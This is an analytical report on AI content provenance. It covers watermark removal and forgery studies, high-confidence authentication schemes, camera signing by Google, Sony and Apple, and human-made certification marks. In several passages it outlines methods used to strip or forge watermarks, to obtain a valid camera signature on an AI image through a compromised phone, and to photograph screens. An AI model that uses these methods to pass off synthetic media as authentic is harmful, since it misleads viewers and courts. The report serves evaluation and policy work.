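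The attacks damaged the pictures to very different degrees. On the researchers' composite quality score, where higher is better, the successful attacks ranged from 1.21 to 3.87, and the one that failed scored 4.07. The researchers describe their own attack as causing no perceptible degradation, which is a little generous for SynthID, because even a milder version changed the typical pixel by about 5% of the full brightness range. As a common rule of thumb, people stop seeing a difference at about 3%. But someone who sees the picture in a feed has no original to compare it with, and Google acknowledges in *SynthID-Image* (2025), its paper on the watermark, that attackers may tolerate visible damage.

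On the eight other watermarks, the stronger of the two attacks cut average bit accuracy to 53%, close to guessing. The number of images that escaped detection can't be worked out from this average alone, because it depends on the length of the hidden message. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector needs 65% of the bits to match in a 40-bit message (26 bits), but only 59% in a 100-bit message. An image with 60% of its bits intact would therefore be detected only if it carried the longer message.

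*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a separate detector on the output of each of six removal attacks and found that all six left detectable traces. The attacks' success rates ranged from 1.1% to 100%. One attack, which had removed SynthID from all of Cao and colleagues' images, worked on only 67% of the images in this study, so an attack's success rate depends heavily on its target.

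Platforms could use such detectors to look for tampering, but each detector had an advantage because it was trained on the attack it was meant to catch. If the traces come from the AI model that redrew the picture, a photo that someone has innocently run through an AI enhancer might also carry similar traces.

### Washing out a text watermark

The more words a paraphrase replaces, the more it weakens a text watermark. In the earlier example, a watermarked text uses the favoured word 80% of the time instead of 50%. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human text would need about 15 words to catch half of the watermarked passages.

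Suppose someone paraphrases the text and replaces half the words without knowing the key. The replacements match the key only half the time, so the match rate falls to 65%, and the detector needs about 60 words. If the paraphrase replaces 90% of the words, the rate is 53% and the detector needs about 1,500. In general, replacing a fraction r of the words multiplies the required length by 1/(1 − r)². Real watermarks are weaker than this one and need longer passages even before paraphrasing.

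An editor who changes a tenth of a long article will barely affect watermark detection, while a thorough rewrite destroys the watermark in anything shorter than a book chapter. Young and colleagues say that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, by hand or with a tool. But some tools add their own watermark. In the EU, ChatGPT's text carries OpenAI's watermark, and paraphrasing it there with a recent Claude model may remove that watermark but adds Anthropic's. Someone trying to deceive readers can pick a model that adds no watermark.

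The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions* adds that attackers can imitate a text watermark, which would make a person's own writing look machine-made. It proposes showing readers where else identical text appears online, possibly including published chatbot records. This would expose copied propaganda without anyone's cooperation, but it would not help against paraphrase, which defeats exact matching even more easily than it defeats a watermark.

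### Making a real photograph look AI-made

An attacker can also forge a mark by copying an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph, and anyone who checks the picture will conclude that it is fake.

Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *WMCopier*, forged the watermark that Amazon uses for its Titan image generator. They trained a model to learn the watermark's statistical pattern from marked images, then added that pattern to four sets of pictures, three of them real photographs. Amazon's detector accepted 99% to 100% of the forgeries in each set, usually with its highest confidence rating. The changes to the pictures were practically invisible. An earlier method succeeded only 28% to 42% of the time and damaged the pictures more. The researchers told Amazon and worked with it on defences.

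That attack relied on thousands of marked images and on Amazon keeping the same watermark. A company could change its watermark regularly, but this may not help for long. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and ETH Zurich, describes a forgery method that needs only one marked image and no knowledge of the watermarking system.

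Companies can also try to detect forgeries. *Reject and Report* (2026) tested an existing check that caught only 20% to 24% of one kind of forgery but flagged 97% to 98% of genuine images that had been blurred.

Attackers often don't need to forge an AI mark. In an attack that Young and colleagues describe, the attacker makes a trivial edit to a real photograph with a mainstream AI tool, so the photograph gets an accurate AI mark. They also mention a variant in which the attacker leaves the photograph unaltered and has an AI produce a close imitation. When a detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, the attacker uses that result to dispute the original.

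Mistakes by checking tools can do the same damage without an attacker. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Lead Stories (2026), another fact-checking organisation, found both false alarms and misses when it checked several images in one Gemini chat. Some of these errors may come from the chatbot rather than the watermark, because Google has Gemini combine the SynthID check with "its own reasoning".

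Google opened a full version of its detector to the public in October (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). A public detector makes a hidden mark useful to ordinary people, but it also gives attackers something to practise on. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which someone queries a detector repeatedly to learn what fools it. They recommend using multiple watermarks or keys before any public release. Keeping the detector private would not have stopped Cao and colleagues, whose attacks never queried it.

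### Microsoft's high-confidence authentication

Young and colleagues offer the most complete plan for handling removed and forged marks. They assume that a company generates an image on its own servers, attaches signed C2PA metadata, adds a watermark containing a reference number, and stores a fingerprint of the image. Databases link the watermark and the fingerprint to a stored copy of the metadata. They then list 60 combinations of results that a checking tool could get after various attacks and errors, and rate how much each combination proves.

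| What the checking tool finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Valid metadata in the file, and its hash matches the picture | 16 | High |
| A watermark that leads to stored metadata, and the hash matches | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to stored metadata, but the hash doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| Only a fingerprint match | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | No conclusion |

The counts are not probabilities. Young and colleagues expect most files to end up in the last row until C2PA is more common.

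The researchers have high confidence in a result only when the picture exactly matches its signed record. A watermark alone doesn't meet this standard, because detection is probabilistic and watermarks can be forged. Fingerprints don't meet it either, because two different pictures can share one, but they can help expose a forged watermark by showing that it belongs to a different picture. The researchers want public tools to show only high-confidence results and leave the rest to forensic specialists.

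The second row is the recovery route, which uses the watermark's reference number to find the stored metadata. It works if a website strips an image's metadata but leaves the picture untouched, and it can also defeat an attacker who swaps in false metadata that doesn't fit the picture.

Metadata is rarely lost without other changes to the image. A screenshot or a recompressed upload changes the pixels, so the hash no longer matches, and the result drops to low confidence even if the watermark is still readable. Under Microsoft's advice, a public tool would then show nothing. The McConnell picture was circulating as a screenshot, so it could not have met the high-confidence standard, yet its watermark correctly revealed the use of AI. Microsoft's rule protects genuine photos from forged watermarks, but it also withholds correct results in cases like this one.

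Recovery can also fail if the watermark is gone, the database is offline, or the company has no record under that number. Attackers could overload a checking service just before they release a false story. Some watermarks have no number to look up. Jia and colleagues, for example, list SynthID's image watermark as detection-only.

A high-confidence result can also be misleading. The tool doesn't check the watermark if the file's metadata is valid, so an attacker could get a high-confidence result by removing all the marks from an AI image and signing it again with a stolen certificate that is still trusted. The defence is to revoke stolen certificates quickly, which requires someone to notice the theft.

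Young and colleagues classify this as a reversal attack, which makes synthetic content look authentic or authentic content look synthetic. They analyze dates in a similar way. Ordinary camera metadata has no signature, so anyone can alter it and pass off a photograph of today's disaster as an old one. Their tools would ignore unsigned metadata. They worry that California's law, which requires platforms to show provenance data in widely adopted formats, could lead platforms to display unsigned metadata anyway.

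They expect attackers with the resources of a state to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, even in combination. They also say that laws demanding permanent marks require something technically infeasible.

### Generators that never mark their output

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users can leave out a separate watermarking step and generate content with no mark to remove. Developers can instead build the watermark into the model itself. Attacks by Cao and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such method, Stable Signature, to the level of guessing.

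From January 2027, California will forbid websites that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering systems that don't mark their output. This should make such systems harder for casual users to find, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Even a small share of unmarked AI images limits what labels can do. If 5% of AI images come from models that don't mark their output, marking all the others gives 95% coverage, below the 96.5% target for a feed that is half AI-made.

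Detectors are the only tool left for these images. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which sophisticated attacks pushed some detectors' catch rate below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In Microsoft's experiments, attacks on one detector succeeded 41% of the time. After the team trained the detector on the attackers' images, the success rate fell to 2%, though an attacker with a new method would probably succeed more often.

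Partly machine-made pictures are even harder to detect. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) tested detectors on 1,950 AI-edited images and 1,950 photographs. The best detector scored an edited image higher than an unedited photo 99% of the time. This fell to 73% when the researchers halved the width and height of every picture; guessing would give 50%. People often shrink pictures for ordinary reasons, without trying to fool a detector.

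Young and colleagues point out that as detectors improve, people trust them more, so the fakes they miss do more harm.

### Which attacks matter more as AI content spreads

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images are AI-made, and the makers of 100 of those have removed the marks to deceive people. If handling strips the marks from 10% of the other 8,900, the unmarked group contains 890 harmless AI images, the 100 deceptive ones and 1,000 genuine photographs.

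Sturdier marks that cut handling losses to 1% would remove 801 AI images from that group, while a watermark tough enough to stop half of the deceivers would remove 50. Surviving ordinary handling therefore matters far more than resisting attack to a reader who wants to know whether an unmarked picture came from a camera, and increasingly so as AI content spreads. Resisting attack matters more to a reader worried about deception, because the 50 images come from deceivers.

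As the share of images made by AI grows, forged AI marks become rarer among marked images but more convincing. Suppose attackers put AI marks on 1% of genuine photographs, and 90% of AI images keep their marks. At an AI share of 5%, about one marked image in six is really a photograph, so its owner can reasonably ask for a second look. At an AI share of 90%, only about one in 800 is, and few people would take the owner's request seriously.

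If cameras and editing apps mark every small AI retouch, most genuine photographs will carry an AI mark, and a forged mark will no longer discredit a picture.

Defenders of watermarking reply that most people never attack watermarks. Google said this spring that its tools had made more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). Hardly any of the people who made them have a reason to remove a watermark. Even deceivers are often careless; whoever made the McConnell picture, for example, left the evidence in it. This is a good argument for marking AI output, because a mark that exposes careless hoaxes and labels ordinary pictures is worth having even if experts can remove it.

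It is a much weaker argument for trusting content that has no mark. If 99% of those 100 billion items kept a readable watermark, a billion would still lack one. Google has also let users remove the visible watermark since August (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The hidden watermark remains, but people have to check for it.

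## Photos signed at capture: adoption and attacks

A camera can sign a photo at the moment of capture, which provides evidence that the picture came from a camera. A missing AI mark can't show this. By December 2026, Google and Apple sold phones that sign photos this way, and Sony sold cameras that do. The three systems differ in who vouches for a photo, what happens to the proof when someone edits the photo, and whether the owner has to turn signing on.

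### Google's Pixel 10

The Pixel 10 automatically signs every JPEG taken with its own camera app. Google's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the design. The phone's security chip creates a fresh pair of keys, and the phone requests a certificate from Google. Google's servers check that the phone is genuine and runs an approved version of Android, how recently it received security updates, and whether the request comes from the registered camera app. When the owner takes a picture, the phone processes it as usual, describes the capture mode in a C2PA record and signs the record.

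Each key signs only one photo. If a phone reused a key, someone could link a photo its owner posted under their real name to one they posted anonymously. Google says it also keeps no logs of details, such as IP addresses, that could connect a certificate to a person. It therefore certifies the phone and the app without knowing who is using them.

The phone can add a signed time to a photo without a connection because it has a second clock, separate from the one its owner can change. This clock keeps working for as long as the phone stays on.

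Google Photos adds a new record to a signed JPEG after any edit, whether or not the edit used AI. If the original photo was unsigned, the app adds a record only for AI edits. A genuine picture from an old phone can therefore end up with a signed record of its AI retouching and no record of the camera.

Lynch and Hanna explain that Google signs ordinary photos so that people won't presume anything unmarked is real. Google wants to classify media by whether it has "verifiable proof of how it was made" instead of as "AI" or "not AI". But nearly every photograph ever taken lacks that proof, so it would fall into the same category as the fakes.

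### Sony's Camera Verify

Sony began providing signed capture to news organisations in 2023 and opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026. A photographer buys a licence for $24.99 a year and installs it on a compatible camera, which then signs still photos automatically. The camera also records depth information at the moment of exposure, which helps to show that it was pointed at a three-dimensional subject rather than a picture on a screen.

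The photographer can adjust the colours or retouch the picture in software that supports C2PA without losing the photo's history. After uploading the photo to Sony, they get a web page called a Camera Verify report, which they can link to in a social media post or send to a client. According to Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, the report shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture and when, names the report's issuer, and summarises later edits. The photographer can hide some of these details, but not all.

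Sony vouches for the results and hosts them on its own site. A report therefore still works if a social network strips the metadata from the picture, as the platforms in the 2026 audit mostly did. But viewers have to follow the link and check that the report is about the picture in front of them.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists a free plan with 30 report credits in the first month and one a month after that. A plan with 30 credits every month costs $7.99 a month, or about $121 a year including the licence. A photojournalist may well find that worth paying, but few people will pay it to authenticate holiday photos.

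### Apple's Reference Image

Apple (2026) objects to signing a photo only after the phone has processed it. A modern phone runs a lot of software between the sensor and the finished picture, and an attacker who controls that software, or who feeds in false data just behind the sensor, can change the picture before the phone signs it. Apple therefore moved the first signature into the sensor.

In Reference mode, the iPhone 18 Pro's main camera sensor starts up in a state that stops its own firmware from changing the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture, using a key that it generated in the factory and never releases. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length and digital zoom. The phone stores the data and signatures as what Apple calls a secure digital negative, alongside an ordinary photo.

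The negative also contains two timestamps from Apple's servers. The phone collects a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the capture. If it received the last token at 2.10 and the next at 2.18, the photo was taken in those eight minutes. If the phone had been offline for three days, that period would be three days. If Apple can't verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the earlier time, a date before the feature existed, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*.

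Nobody can view the negative as a normal picture until the owner "develops" it by sending it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff can't see the data. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the security chip belong to the same phone. A neural network then scores whether the data has the physical characteristics of real sensor output. Finally, the servers turn the data into a JPEG with as little processing as possible, and Apple signs it. The signature combines two methods, one designed to resist quantum computers, because people may need a photo as evidence decades from now.

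The owner has an ordinary photo to edit freely and a reference image that nobody can change without breaking the signature. If the owner uses AI to erase a car from the ordinary photo, the car remains in the reference image. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the Photos app shows the two together so people can compare them.

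This suits partly machine-made pictures much better than an AI label or a watermark does, because viewers can see exactly what changed.

| | Pixel 10 | Sony Camera Verify | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No, but automatic once the photographer installs a paid licence | No |
| Who vouches | Google, for the phone and the app | Sony, for the camera and the report | Apple, for the finished picture |
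| What happens after an edit | Google Photos adds a record of it | C2PA software records it, and the report summarises it | The edit affects only the ordinary photo |
| Where people see the proof | Apps and sites that read C2PA | A web page | Recent Apple software |

### AI processing inside the camera

Every digital photograph is partly made by software. Each point on a typical colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, so software estimates the other two colour values, a step called demosaicing. Phones usually then reduce noise, merge several exposures and sharpen the result, increasingly with AI. A company that signs photos has to decide how much of this processing still counts as taking a picture.

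Google signs the processed picture and describes how the phone made it, with a description that depends on the capture mode. Google says its credentials cover Pixel photos taken "with and without AI". Viewers can find out that the camera used AI, but Google decides which kinds of processing to mention.

Apple avoids most of the problem by doing little processing. Its servers demosaic the image, adjust its brightness range and compress the file, and outside experts can examine the software that does this. Rechsteiner expects reference images to look duller than the photos people are used to. People will probably keep posting the ordinary version and save the reference image in case of a dispute, so most viewers will never see the signed image.

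A commenter on Schneier's *Apple's Verified Photography System* (2026) observed that people want two different things from signed photos. A whistleblower wants to show exactly what the sensor captured without being traceable, while a photographer defending a copyright wants to show that a particular camera made the finished picture, even if it combines several exposures. Apple built its system for the whistleblower, and Sony's reports suit the photographer much better.

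### How many photos carry a signature

Sony supports signing on ten models, including two FX video cameras. Leica builds C2PA signing into several cameras, and Canon launched a system for news organisations in May 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic have backed the standard without releasing a product, according to Stout. Apple's feature works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only with the main camera. Other Android developers can also use Google's tools for proving that a phone and app are genuine, so their camera apps could adopt Google's design.

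A growing number of apps and services show the Pixel's credentials, though many belong to Google. BGR's *Google's Pixel 10 Is Loaded With AI Photo Features* lists Google Lens, Google's image search and Circle to Search as places to see them, with Google Photos to follow. In September 2026, The News International's *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo* reported that the app could show the history of a photo, video or audio file in a chat. YouTube displays a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos, and Instagram planned to label Pixel photos as camera-captured.

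Apple's reference images are less portable. They can be viewed only on devices running iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27, so someone with an Android phone can't check a picture that an iPhone owner sends. Apple has opened the feature to other companies' apps on its own systems. One of Schneier's commenters argued that Apple could have done the same thing with C2PA and made its photos compatible with everyone else's. Apple mainly objects that a C2PA record begins after capture and that viewers can't tell if a later step in the editing chain has failed. But a reference image has no editing chain, so it isn't obvious why the finished file couldn't also carry a C2PA record.

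These lists of products are little help in estimating how many pictures in a feed have a usable signature, and Lynch and Hanna give no count of signed photos. That share is the product of several fractions. Suppose that 20% of the photos on a platform come from phones that can sign, and that the platform reads the signature on half of those before stripping it. If the phones sign by default, 10% of the photos on the platform get a badge. If signing is a special mode that people use for 2% of their pictures, only 0.2% get one.

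Signing by default therefore increases adoption far more than adding a few more camera models. Paid licences and special modes can still work in newsrooms, because an editor can require photographers to use them.

### An AI image that passed as a Pixel photo

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a public C2PA checking site identified as an unedited photo from the Pixel camera app. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) also showed a YouTube video with a "captured with a camera" notice, although no camera had captured it.

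Google's checks establish that a phone is genuine and started up with approved software, but they can't reliably tell whether someone has since taken control of the operating system. Even then, the security chip keeps its keys secret, but it will sign whatever the compromised system gives it. Buchanan therefore got a valid signature on a false claim that a camera took the picture, without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key.

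Lynch and Hanna had acknowledged that the system depends on an intact phone with current security updates. Buchanan replied that updates aren't enough. He wrote that public attacks worked on fully updated Pixels at the time, and that governments and forensics companies collect attacks that nobody else knows about. He also used a hardware weakness that he thinks Google can't realistically fix in phones people already own. He reports testing only the Pixel 8a and 9a himself, not the 10, but his argument applies to Android's whole method of checking phones.

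He had told the companies concerned at least 90 days earlier. On the day he published, Google appears to have removed the camera notice from his YouTube video, and he posted another video. In October, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a photo altered after signing could still pass verification with a valid timestamp.

Most hoaxers would not go to the trouble of taking over a phone to sign a single fake picture. But an attacker who has done it once can sign any number of images with almost no extra work. That makes the forgery rate hard to predict, and when most images are AI-made, a small increase in forgeries can make a signature worthless.

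Apple's design should stop this attack, because the sensor signs the pixels before the operating system receives them. Buchanan, writing before Apple released it, expected Apple's control of both the hardware and the software to be a significant advantage. Apple says that even a jailbreak, which gives someone full control of an iPhone's software, shouldn't undermine a reference image. But the system was less than three months old in early December, so outsiders had had little time to test that claim.

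### Withdrawing trust after a failure

Every company that signs photos needs a plan for system failures. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 after a security flaw, and Stout reported in December 2026 that the service had not returned. A fault in one maker's system can leave all the honest photographers who use its cameras without proof for more than a year.

Apple can revoke photos more selectively, either one at a time or all those from one sensor, including pictures that people have already shared. Its servers keep a private record of which photo came from which sensor, but they don't store the photos themselves. Viewers' devices check pictures against a stored list of revoked ones, so Apple doesn't learn which picture someone is viewing.

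Google's stronger privacy makes it harder to clean up after a phone is compromised. If Google can't tell which photos came from the same Pixel, it can't find the phone's other forgeries after catching one. Apple chose to keep and protect the information that links photos from the same phone. This makes revocation possible, but it also creates a record that a government could demand or an intruder could steal.

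Revocation can also hurt honest people. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that Apple keeps a running score for each camera. If a series of photos drifts too far from what the sensor should produce, Apple can revoke everything from that sensor. Apple doesn't disclose how the AI model behind the score works, which Gregory finds defensible because publication would help attackers. But a photographer whose pictures Apple revoked by mistake would struggle to contest a secret score. One of Schneier's commenters suggested that someone might compromise a journalist's phone so that real evidence would lose its signature.

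### Photographed screens and staged scenes

The simplest way to get a camera's signature on an AI image is to display the image and photograph it. This takes no technical skill, and every signature in the resulting file is valid. Buchanan predicted that attackers would use methods like this if Apple's hardware proved secure. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this problem as soon as Apple published its design.

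Sony has the clearest defence, because its cameras measure depth during the exposure. If the subject is flat, the check can't confirm that the camera captured a three-dimensional scene. Stout notes that the check is inconclusive in some conditions. A genuine photo can also have a flat subject, such as a document or painting, so a missing depth result doesn't prove fraud.

Gregory points out that Apple doesn't say in its paper whether its fraud analysis checks for photographed screens, though specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Apple's neural network tests whether the data came from a real sensor, as it does when someone photographs a screen. Unless Apple also looks for signs of the screen, this kind of forgery could get a perfect score.

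None of the three systems detects a staged scene, because the actors really are in front of the camera at the recorded time. Sony says its system verifies how a photo was made, not whether the claims about the photo are true.

A signature helps prevent one common deception, passing off an old photo as new. A reference image with an eight-minute window can't pass as a photo of a riot that happened a month later. But Apple's verification doesn't rely on location, so a photo of a riot in one city could still circulate as a photo of another riot on the same afternoon. Preventing that would mean recording the photographer's location, which some photographers can't safely reveal.

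### Anonymous witnesses and people with old phones

Apple argues that C2PA systems can endanger photographers by tying a picture to the public identity of a person or device. That describes some systems, including Sony's, whose reports name whoever issued them, but not the Pixel's, which uses each key only once so that nobody can connect two photos. Apple signs every reference image itself, which also prevents outsiders from telling whether two pictures came from the same phone. Schneier writes in his summary that the system can verify that several images came from the same phone, but Apple's paper contradicts this, as one of his commenters noticed.

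The protection begins only when the owner develops the negative. Another commenter on the same post quotes Apple's warning that an undeveloped photo may reveal the phone's serial number, and the full frame even if the photographer zoomed in. A witness who sends the original file straight to a newspaper could therefore reveal more than an ordinary photo would.

The witness needs Apple's servers to develop the negative safely, and a government could block access to them. The phone can store the undeveloped negative indefinitely. After the owner develops it, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner saves it.

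Many witnesses won't be able to sign photos at capture. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199, according to Apple (2026). At launch, Apple's feature was unavailable in China because of regulatory requirements, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them. Bystanders who film an atrocity get little help even with the right equipment, because Apple's system produces only still images and Sony offers video verification only to news organisations.

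Better security could exclude more people. Google could respond to forgeries by refusing certificates to phones without the latest updates. Many old phones no longer receive updates, so their owners would no longer be able to sign photos.

Customers also have very few companies to choose from. If Google, Sony or Apple makes a mistake, changes its prices or leaves a country, its customers can't simply switch to another signer. Google makes the Pixel, certifies its photos and runs YouTube, where some of the badges appear. Apple's customers have no alternative to Apple as the signer. One of Schneier's commenters wrote, unenthusiastically, that "Apple will vouch for the image after you upload it to their servers."

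### Gregory's case for optional proof

Sam Gregory has wanted something like Reference Image for well over a decade. Fifteen years ago, people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Gregory's colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, worked with developers at the Guardian Project on tools for recording trustworthy photos and video. They argued that every camera should have a "proof mode" that a witness could switch on to answer such claims.

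Apple, which briefed Gregory before the launch, meets much of that request. Gregory praises it for basing proof on the sensor, for not making people reveal who they are to be believed, and for preparing for failure. The owner also chooses separately whether to take a picture in Reference mode and whether to develop it, so a witness can keep the negative private for months and develop it only if someone in power claims the picture is fake.

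Optional proof also does less harm to people who don't use it, because a missing signature means little as long as few genuine photos have one. If nearly all cameras signed photos by default, people with old phones would have to explain why their real photos had no signature.

The drawback is that people must choose Reference mode before they know a picture will matter. Someone who grabs a phone to photograph a sudden assault may well use whichever mode is already open. The Pixel would sign that picture by default, so it protects unprepared witnesses better, if they own a recent model.

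Signing will become harder for some photographers to skip than for others. A professional with a signing camera has time to prepare and knows that people may dispute the pictures. If most news photographers sign their work, editors could reasonably ask why a contested photo is unsigned, even if signatures are still rare among photos in general. The editors would need to know what equipment the photographer had before treating the missing signature as suspicious, and someone scrolling through a feed usually can't find that out.

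## Certificates for human-made text, art and music

A camera can sign the pictures it takes, so an editor can ask a photojournalist why a disputed picture has no signature. A novelist has no equivalent device. A sentence has the same characters whether its author typed it or pasted it from a chatbot. A laptop could sign every keystroke, but the signatures wouldn't show whether the typist was composing the words or copying them from another screen.

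An illustrator may work on a picture for days in software that also accepts imported images. A microphone could sign a live performance, but producers assemble much recorded music from separate takes, samples and software instruments, so there is no single moment to sign. Even a signed recording of a singer wouldn't show who or what wrote the song.

People who make human-made text, art or music must either ask the public to trust them or find someone to vouch for them. BBC News' *Is this product 'human-made'?* counted at least eight schemes for this in March 2026, and The Verge's *Really, you made this without AI?* (Weatherbed, 2026) counted at least 12 a month later.

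### Why sellers might prove it unasked

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when sellers will reveal the quality of their goods without being legally required to. In both models the seller knows more than the buyer and may keep quiet, but can't get away with a false claim.

Suppose readers would pay $12 for a novel that a person wrote alone, $8 for one written with a lot of AI help and $4 for one that a machine wrote. If the three kinds are equally common and nobody can tell them apart, every novel sells for the average, $8. If authors can then prove for free how they work, those who wrote alone will do so and charge $12. The remaining novels are worth $6 on average, so authors who had AI help gain by proving that they did at least some of the writing and charging $8. Only machine-written novels are left without proof, so readers can infer that a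 novel without proof is machine-written and will pay $4 for it, even though nobody required its publisher to disclose this.

Certifying human work would avoid the worst weakness of AI labels, which is that they depend on people who often have reasons to hide their use of AI. Weatherbed thinks it is more likely to succeed for roughly this reason. There is some evidence that sellers expect readers to care. The romance author Coral Hart, who made a six-figure sum after producing more than 200 AI-generated novels in a year, told The New York Times that disclosure would damage the business because of the "strong stigma" around AI.

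But the argument holds only if sellers can easily prove their claims, false claims are hard to get away with, and buyers and sellers agree on what the claims mean. All three conditions are hard to meet for human-made work.

### Badges anyone can download

Not By AI offers badges for websites, books, films and much else. Creators may use a badge if they estimate that humans made at least 90% of the content, Allen Hsu of Not By AI told Website Planet. Nobody checks the estimate. BBC News reports that people can download this badge and others like it, free or for a fee, with little or no auditing. Another site, human-made.it, offers free badges and has a form for reporting people who misuse them.

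Faking such a badge takes no more effort than using it honestly. As with forged camera signatures, false badges can outnumber honest ones once most content is machine-made. If 100 of 1,000 articles are human-written, and half of those and 20% of the 900 machine-written ones display a badge, only 50 of the 230 badged articles, or 22%, are human-written. The number of badges would therefore be a poor guide to how much work is human-made. A badge may still be useful on a blog whose readers already trust the writer, but those readers would also believe a plain statement that a person wrote it.

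### The Authors Guild's legal promise

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, attaches legal consequences to the claim that a book is human-written. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, the Guild's Human Authored logo is a registered certification mark, a kind of trademark that others may use only on the owner's terms. An author registers a book and signs an agreement that it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. The Guild then issues a registration number, which readers can look up in a public database. Registration is free for Guild members and costs other authors $10 a title.

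The Guild doesn't vet authors' books, because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text. Veriff, a third-party company, checks the authors' identity documents. Literary Hub wrote that authors submit their work for third-party verification, which makes the process sound stricter than it is.

The Guild rejects the criticism that this is merely an honour system. It argues that authors already sign promises to their publishers that a book is original, and publishers rely on these without investigating each one. The comparison is fair for an author with a career to lose, but weaker for someone who can publish under a dozen pen names. The identity check helps, as does a limit on how many new titles an author can register each year, which makes it hard for someone with 200 AI novels to certify them all.

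In a reply on Friedman's publishing website, the Guild compared its mark to labels such as "gluten free" and Energy Star. A laboratory can measure the gluten in a loaf, but the Guild says nobody can reliably test whether a machine wrote a text. To win a case against a cheat, the Guild would have to show that a machine wrote the text. It might find other evidence, such as a collaborator's account or a chatbot's reply left in the manuscript.

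Whether a false registration pays depends on how likely the Guild is to prove it. If the Guild could prove one in a hundred and the penalty were $10,000, lying would cost $110 on average, including the $10 fee, and a false mark would pay if it brought in more than that. The Guild says enforcement can easily cost six figures. Non-members pay $10 per registration, so raising $100,000 would take 10,000 of their registrations, and some of that money has to pay for identity checks.

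By March 2026, a little over a year after the launch, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub. Those titles are a tiny fraction of the books on sale, so readers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. The numbers may grow because the Authors Guild has opened the scheme to non-members and planned to license the mark to publishers in batches.

The Writers' Union of Canada started its own version in late November 2026. Degen, who worked on it, reports in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026) that close to 100 authors had registered by the next morning. Degen has years of drafts that could support such a declaration but doesn't want to produce them, and says the label is "not about proof. It's about a promise." "Promise" is a more honest word for these schemes than "certified". A promise can be good evidence when the reader knows something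 about the person making it, but a buyer choosing between two unfamiliar names online usually doesn't.

### Showing the drafts

Most of the services Weatherbed looked into ask creators to show a human auditor their working process, such as sketches or drafts. Weatherbed calls this the most reliable method available, but extremely labour-intensive.

Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a British certification scheme that works through publishers. It reviews "creation accounts, manuscript history, and signature analysis", then gives an approved title a mark and a QR code that readers can use to check it. The company's founders chose not to use detection software. One of them, Dennys, told Publishers Weekly that it was "too vulnerable to being deceived and making mistakes".

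A manuscript history is better evidence than a badge because novelists produce one as they write, while a cheat has to fabricate it. Chatbots have made fabrication easier. Someone could generate a finished novel, then ask for an outline, a clumsy first draft and some crossed-out scenes. An auditor might catch this by asking the author why a character disappeared between drafts, but such interviews take time, and Books By People advertises a "short review" that is "quick to complete".

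Whether reviewers look at every book also matters. The company's site describes a review of each title, but Rare Book Monthly says the company looks at a publisher's editorial practices and checks some samples. If two of a publisher's 30 titles are machine-written, a reviewer who checks three at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, even without making any mistakes.

The company says the UK's Intellectual Property Office has examined and approved its regulations. The office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/028* (2026) listed them as provisionally accepted in July 2026. The office was assessing the rules for using a trademark, so neither provisional nor full approval is evidence that reviewers can spot a fake manuscript.

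Publishers apply free of charge and, if accepted, pay an annual fee based on how many titles they publish, according to Books By People's *Become a Certified Publisher*. Fees like this stop the chain of disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom described. Suppose that reviewing a book costs $400, that readers pay $12 for a human-written book and $4 for a machine-written one, and that half of all books are machine-written. An unmarked book then sells for $8, so a certificate adds $4 a copy and pays for itself after 100 copies. Certificates become a better investment as AI content spreads. If 90% of books are machine-written, an unmarked book sells for $4.80, and a certificate pays for itself after 56 copies. But even if readers assumed that every unmarked book came from a machine, an author who expected to sell fewer than 50 copies would lose money on the review. Some human-written books with small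 audiences would therefore always go unmarked, and readers would undervalue them.

### Recording the work as it happens

A recording made during the work is harder to fake afterwards than a set of drafts. Writing software can log each keystroke, deletion and pasted passage with a timestamp, and an illustrator can film the screen or the desk. The main drawbacks are the loss of privacy and some effort, though the software does most of the recording.

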